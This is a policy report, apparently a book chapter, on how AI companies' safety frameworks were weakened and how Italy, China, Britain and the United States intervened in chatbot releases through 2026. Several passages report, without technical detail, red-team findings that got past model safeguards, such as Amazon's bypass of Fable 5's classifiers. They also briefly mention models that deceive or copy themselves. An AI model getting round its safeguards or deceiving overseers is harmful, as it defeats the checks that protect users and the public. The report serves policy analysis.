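A company can avoid breaking a rule by writing it loosely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The researchers scored only what companies had written, and a firm may be more careful in practice.

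Vague wording often made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their word. They wrote that they "may consider" an action or would act "as appropriate". In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was unclear.

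Companies have also loosened rules that were once specific. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies' changelogs and blog posts about the revisions omitted 30% of all material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject without saying what had changed. Companies failed to clearly announce the change for 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

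| Company and new version | Earlier rule | Later rule | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk, if necessary with interim measures | Nothing about this change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep giving outside researchers and governments access, to deepen testing | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | Nothing about this change |
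| xAI, August 2025 | Have outside red teams test its safeguards | It "may" show vetted teams unredacted documents | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A danger threshold with an example: AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Review the framework every six months | Review it at least every twelve | It was aligning with regulatory obligations |
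| Meta, 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | It listed the change |

The 75% figure may make the trend look worse than it is. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, just under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, and gave a minor change the same weight as a major one. AI models did much of the initial classification and all the independent checking. Bengio and colleagues point out that several developers expanded their frameworks in 2025 to cover more dangers, such as AI that manipulates people. A company may also have good reasons to replace an early rule that proved impractical.

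Timing can make a change look more suspicious. OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a severe risk, so OpenAI did not have to rate o3 for it. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for users and by investigating misuse. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI announced this provision and said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any relaxation.

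Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The change meant the company no longer had to protect the model's weights from certain sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic said its controls would still address most insider threats, and it published a copy of the policy with the changes marked.

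Anthropic usually publishes such copies, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained that decision at length, but according to Zhu, its account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, readers could not learn from it that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

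### Promises that companies kept

Companies have kept some promises even when doing so took time or money. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy required stronger protections in that case, and the company added them before launch. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out computer tasks, after rating its biological abilities as High. OpenAI gave up more when it applied its rules to Astra in August 2026, although it interpreted the required halt as a partial pause.

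Ten of the 16 companies that first promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by December 2025. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements in 2024 that let the US government test their models, which fulfilled part of their White House promise to share information.

Anthropic also disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of required tests three days late, and that in other cases it had not met the full letter of its policy. It judged that none of these lapses had created much risk. Outsiders had little ability to check that judgement, or to discover the lapses without Anthropic's disclosure.

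## How governments first intervened: Italy, China and the testing institutes

Some governments acted before it was clear whether companies would keep their promises. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks, China began reviewing chatbots before launch, and Britain and the United States founded institutes to test frontier models.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the head of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities impose such a ban while they investigate. Because the regulation protects people's data, the Garante had no reason to examine whether the model could help someone with hacking or making chemical weapons.

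The Garante stepped in after press reports about the bug that had exposed ChatGPT subscribers' payment details. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts its wider objections. The regulator saw no legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model. Some of what ChatGPT wrote about people was false. OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13 but had no way of checking users' ages, so children might receive unsuitable answers.

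The order covered data, but OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing what they typed. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023), and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

OpenAI's leaders met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and six days later the board set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban suspended. The table lists the main conditions and OpenAI's responses, which are drawn partly from Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

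| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to everyone, including non-users, how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Published a notice and put its privacy policy on the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Added online forms, including one that let all European users keep their chats out of training |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Offered erasure |
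| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead, which users can object to |
| Ask users in Italy their age | 30 April | Asked them to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent |
| Run a public information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | The Garante later found that it had not done so |

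ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI as "excited to welcome" its Italian users back. Some of the changes were weak. A child could pass the age check by lying, which is why the Garante had also demanded a plan for stronger checks by the end of May. OpenAI also kept the model it had already trained on the disputed data.

Even so, one country's regulator had changed a product for users across Europe within a month. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI had not made them in the four months before the order.

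### What the suspension cost

Economists used the ban to study how much ChatGPT helped programmers, because Italians lost access suddenly while people in neighbouring countries kept it. They compared activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and got conflicting results.

The first study appeared while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users and reported that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks.

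Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. They no longer found the large drop. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, at least for the first two days. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code often contained errors that beginners struggled to spot.

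Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, they found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners lost the most. Italians also took up new programming languages less often.

The longer window suits software better, because people write it over weeks, but it also leaves more time for other events to affect only one country. Productivity here means the number of projects started and code changes submitted, and more changes do not always mean better software. The 6.4% is an average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If a third of the Italians had been using it, those users would have had to lose nearly a fifth of their output to produce that average, which is a large loss for a tool only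 four months old.

The ban seems to have reduced some programmers' output, though how much is uncertain. None of the three studies measured the ban's possible benefits, such as how many people used the new forms to protect their data.

### The fine and the court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. It accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, not informing people properly, launching without age checks and not carrying out the media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

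OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU normally answers to the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case for a fine, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main EU office.

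The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on those it considered ongoing. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed. Relying on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection board, the judge held that when a company gains a main office elsewhere in the EU, an authority must hand over any case it has not finally decided. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

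By the time of the judgment, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The temporary ban therefore achieved more than the fine. Authorities elsewhere had similar success with quick interruptions. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

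Interruptions work because a company loses users every day it stays offline, whereas it can contest a fine for years. They also give a regulator great power based on evidence that no court has yet tested. An order like Italy's could not have withdrawn the LLaMA weights people were sharing that same month.

### China's approval system

China instead required approval before launch. It already had rules for recommendation algorithms when Baidu, the country's largest search company, announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. Draft rules for generative AI followed soon afterwards, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023.

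The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that have "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, which describes almost any general chatbot. A company first assesses its own service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials then test the service before the national office adds it to a public list. A chatbot also needs a separate filing for its algorithm (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model can use a simpler local registration.

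This is officially a "filing", but a company has to complete it before opening its chatbot to the public, so it works much like a licence. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, and several other firms, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, launched approved chatbots at about the same time.

The number of approved services has grown quickly since then. The table combines CAC figures reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market.

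| Date | Total services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| June 2026 | 988 |

Another 598 apps had registered by June 2026. The regulator lists only the services that pass, so these totals are weak evidence of how strict the system is. Most of the listed services are specialised products, not frontier chatbots.

### What China tests for

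A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism and pornography. The other four are discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

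The chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a second set, which the company has chosen because a chatbot should not answer them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, on subjects such as China's government, history and culture. Without this last rule, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

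China's system tests for some ordinary harms, but political control is central to it. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were checking models' answers on politically sensitive topics, including questions about President Xi Jinping. The standard included a request that developers watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but no test for those dangers.

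China's approval system therefore offers little protection against the dangers that most supporters of American licensing worry about. It did not stop Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) from publishing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public.

China's standard shows that a regulator can deal with conflicting goals, which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned about, by setting a numerical threshold for each. It allows a few bad answers and a few needless refusals. A country that wanted to test for hacking or weapons could set similar thresholds, if it had tests it trusted.

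### Delay and competitiveness

Baidu released Ernie Bot to the public five and a half months after announcing it, while Google released Bard six weeks after its announcement. But the review may not have caused all of Baidu's delay, because most of the wait came before the rules took effect and Baidu could use the time to improve its chatbot. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

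Alibaba and DeepSeek have reached the frontier under this system, even though a few months matter a great deal in this industry. Nobody can say how much of their remaining lag behind American developers comes from the reviews, because the United States has also restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips since October 2022. The rules may even have helped domestic companies by keeping out foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT.

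China's experience weakens the claim that any approval requirement would cripple an AI industry, but it is less useful for predicting how long an American licence would take. A Chinese company can prepare for a review by running its own questions through the chatbot, and officials can judge an answer about politics by reading it. Finding out whether a model can break into a power grid, by contrast, takes experts, computing power and time.

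### From Bletchley to the testing institutes

Britain and the United States began by trying to find out what models can do. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate on the risks. A smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

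Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Britain and the United States later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

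Companies were slow to share unreleased models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute access before launch. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that people had expected the American body, CAISI, to move from safety to speeding up AI development under President Trump. But it kept testing, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before and after release. By then Google and Microsoft had been selling chatbots for about three years. CAISI also renegotiated its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's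 priorities. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after his predecessor reportedly lost the job within four days.

### What the institutes can afford to test

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. It says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. CAISI's budget of about $15 million is less than a fifth of the British institute's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing equalled CAISI's annual budget roughly every three and a half hours.

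An institute's budget affects the results of its tests as well as how many it can run. A model that fails to break into a system in ten attempts may succeed if it gets a thousand attempts or more time to reason. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests could understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded institute might therefore reassure the public about a model that criminals with more money could use to do serious damage.

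Test results also go out of date. The AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, so a result from one model is weak evidence about the next.

### Whether a test has changed a release

The institutes' tests have led companies to change some products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and that it had changed its software and retrained its filters in response. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that, combined with another technique, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way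 round them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. This is progress since 2023, when OpenAI itself chose nearly all of GPT-4's outside testers. But in these examples, the companies decided which repairs were good enough and when to launch, and they supplied much of the public account of what the testers found.

At first, neither institute had the power to demand access to a model or stop its release. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse access, and an institute that criticised its partners too harshly might not see their next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British body as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A government may also intervene without using its testing body. Sexton notes, for example, that the US officials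 who received the warning about Fable 5 in June 2026 had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry write technical standards. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of a legal right to access models and of a power to stop them among the gaps in British regulation. The committee also drew attention to irreversible releases, such as open weights.

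### The Manchester Compact

Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, to adopt it while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
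2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British institute is to publish proposed standards for the G20 to discuss. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The government also announced £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to testing models.

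An agreement that included both the United States and China would cover the home countries of nearly all frontier developers, which neither Italy nor Britain can do alone. It would take time, and Britain plans to seek it before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until then, the British institute still needs companies' permission to test their models. Burnham's first aim requires that people be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, but the proposal leaves open whether they would work for the developer or for a government.

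## How the United States took control of releases in 2026

In 2026 American officials went much further than British officials. In June they made Anthropic withdraw two models and decided which customers could use OpenAI's newest one. Congress had passed no law authorizing this, and President Trump had just signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement.

### An order cancelled, then signed

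Trump scrapped Biden's reporting rules for AI companies at the start of his second term. His officials grew more worried in spring 2026, after Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

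Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly supported the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing.

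Writing in Lawfare, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as modest as a federal policy on frontier AI could be. They accepted that a 90-day review would slow the companies that took part, and that officials who helped choose the early users could favour some firms over others. But they warned, 17 days before the order against Fable 5, that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure once a dangerous model appeared.

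Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had shortened the review from 90 days to 30.

### Section 3 of the order

Most of the order concerns the security of the government's own computers, but Section 3 covers frontier models. The table summarises that section's clauses, based on the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

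| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Officials create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Where the threshold lies |
| 3(b)(i) | A developer may ask whether a model it is still building counts | How soon officials must answer |
| 3(b)(ii) | A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" | What happens if officials find a danger |
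| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access | How they should choose |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release | Whether officials may use other laws |

The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with partners such as banks or power companies, so the public could wait much longer. A developer could refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal among the possible gaps in the design, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews too short to find the risks.

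Section 5(a) of the order preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, so the disclaimer in section 3(c) limited only what officials could do under section 3. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so if officials restricted a model under a different law, the developer could not sue them for breaking the disclaimer.

### Fable 5 goes offline

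Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said officials had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

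Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to act. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

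Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

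### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to stagger the launch. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI proposed customers, and officials responded.

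The preview began on 26 June with about 20 approved companies. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical level in the company's safety framework, so the government was more cautious than OpenAI's rules required.

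CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he did not describe them.

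### From voluntary to binding

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. This accurately described the executive order. But OpenAI had good reason to agree to the government's request, because when it received the request, Anthropic's newest models were offline under threat of criminal penalties.

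In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler came close to stating the threat openly, replying that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

Dean Ball, the policy researcher who proposed private certification, had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done*, written in late June shortly before he joined OpenAI, he argued that the order had created an involuntary licence whose requirements not even the officials in charge knew. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release because they had no safety standard to reassure them. He was right about the missing requirements, but officials cleared both companies' models within a few weeks.

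Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thought the policy was terrible but did not blame the order. He argued in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that officials would have stepped in anyway because the hacking danger was real. The timing supports him, since Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law and officials had not yet built the review system that Trump had ordered. Still, the order gave officials a model for what to request from OpenAI, including early access and a list of trusted partners. The export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused.

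### The evidence against Fable 5

Sacks defended the controls, although he had helped delay the voluntary order three weeks earlier. He said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

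Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Fable had found some software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

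The design of Anthropic's safeguards helps explain the disagreement. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a wide safety margin. A user who gets one blocked request through may therefore have received only harmless help. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock many kinds of dangerous help, would be far more serious, and no tester had found one.

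Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, later began drafting a common way to judge such findings. They proposed to score each one on four points:

1. How much it adds to what a user could do with other tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. Anthropic also considered the finding narrow. The government has published no evidence against either judgement. In Axios's *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, a source said a shared scale like this might have prevented the export controls.

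Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Officials may have had classified information, and Kessler told Congress that they had acted on their own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. But when members asked him who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Stopping such a capable model for a few days while experts checked Amazon's report would be easy to defend, but officials have published nothing that justifies stopping it for 18 days.

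### Legal authority and appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The letter cited two legal powers, neither of which easily justifies Lutnick's order. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but it comes with a process of public notice and consultation between departments. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Lutnick had followed that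 process. Kessler later said that other departments had not conducted a review because the law did not require one.

A more basic problem is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the person has to receive the technology, and a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

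The government could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. In the same essay, Rozenshtein doubted that this would be enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished, machine-readable form of a program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. He saw a stronger case for controlling particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use restricted technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

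The government therefore had a plausible claim to control the weights but a weak claim to control ordinary use of the chatbot. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew them a week later. As with Italy's order against ChatGPT, the interruption took effect long before a judge could rule on whether it was lawful.

Anthropic had few ways to contest the decision. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but applications go to the department that imposed the requirement. The 2018 law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,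 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that he set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. An OpenAI customer that officials left off the list also had nobody to appeal to.

### Equal treatment

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request to limit the launch |
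| Warning | About 90 minutes from the formal order | About a month of talks, though the limit on customers came late |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |

Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. Fable was already in public use when Amazon raised the alarm, but GPT-5.6 had not launched, so negotiating with OpenAI had fewer drawbacks for officials. A source told Axios that the government intervened with OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Mowshowitz took the government's request to OpenAI as a sign that officials were not simply trying to cripple Anthropic.

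Other facts point towards favouritism. Officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the controls while his department was in a legal fight with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company had to do to remove it. The evidence does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because they had no public standard for comparing the two companies.

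### What the delay cost

Ball warned that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, 18 days offline is 15% of it. He also feared that investors would stop paying for data centres if American companies could sell their best models only to a short list of domestic customers, but neither restriction lasted long enough to show whether they would.

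Mowshowitz considered the first few weeks of a delay mostly harmless, because companies often rush their launches and could use the extra time. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing during the preview anyway. He expected the harm to grow sharply if reviews took months, since the best Chinese models would get closer to the models Americans could buy. A delayed launch also does little to slow development, because OpenAI could keep building its next model while officials reviewed GPT-5.6. Longer reviews would therefore widen the gap between the models that company staff use and those available to everyone else.

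Security teams that had been using Fable and Mythos to find flaws in their own software also lost access to them. Ball pointed out that Anthropic also lost the everyday use that would have shown where its filters were too strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* made a similar complaint, arguing that government control of access should not become "the long-term default".

### The unpublished August framework

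Trump's order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not publish the framework. Outsiders had expected to read it, because the order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the government did not have to share a document widely merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

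People familiar with the framework described parts of it to reporters. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, they would keep the model in a secure environment during the review, log all access and limit their own employees' use of it. The limit on employee use is important because most release rules do not cover internal use.

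Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That spares their developers a review but leaves out the Chinese models that officials worry about most. Only a handful of large companies took part in the briefing. Smaller laboratories could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model, and they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved.

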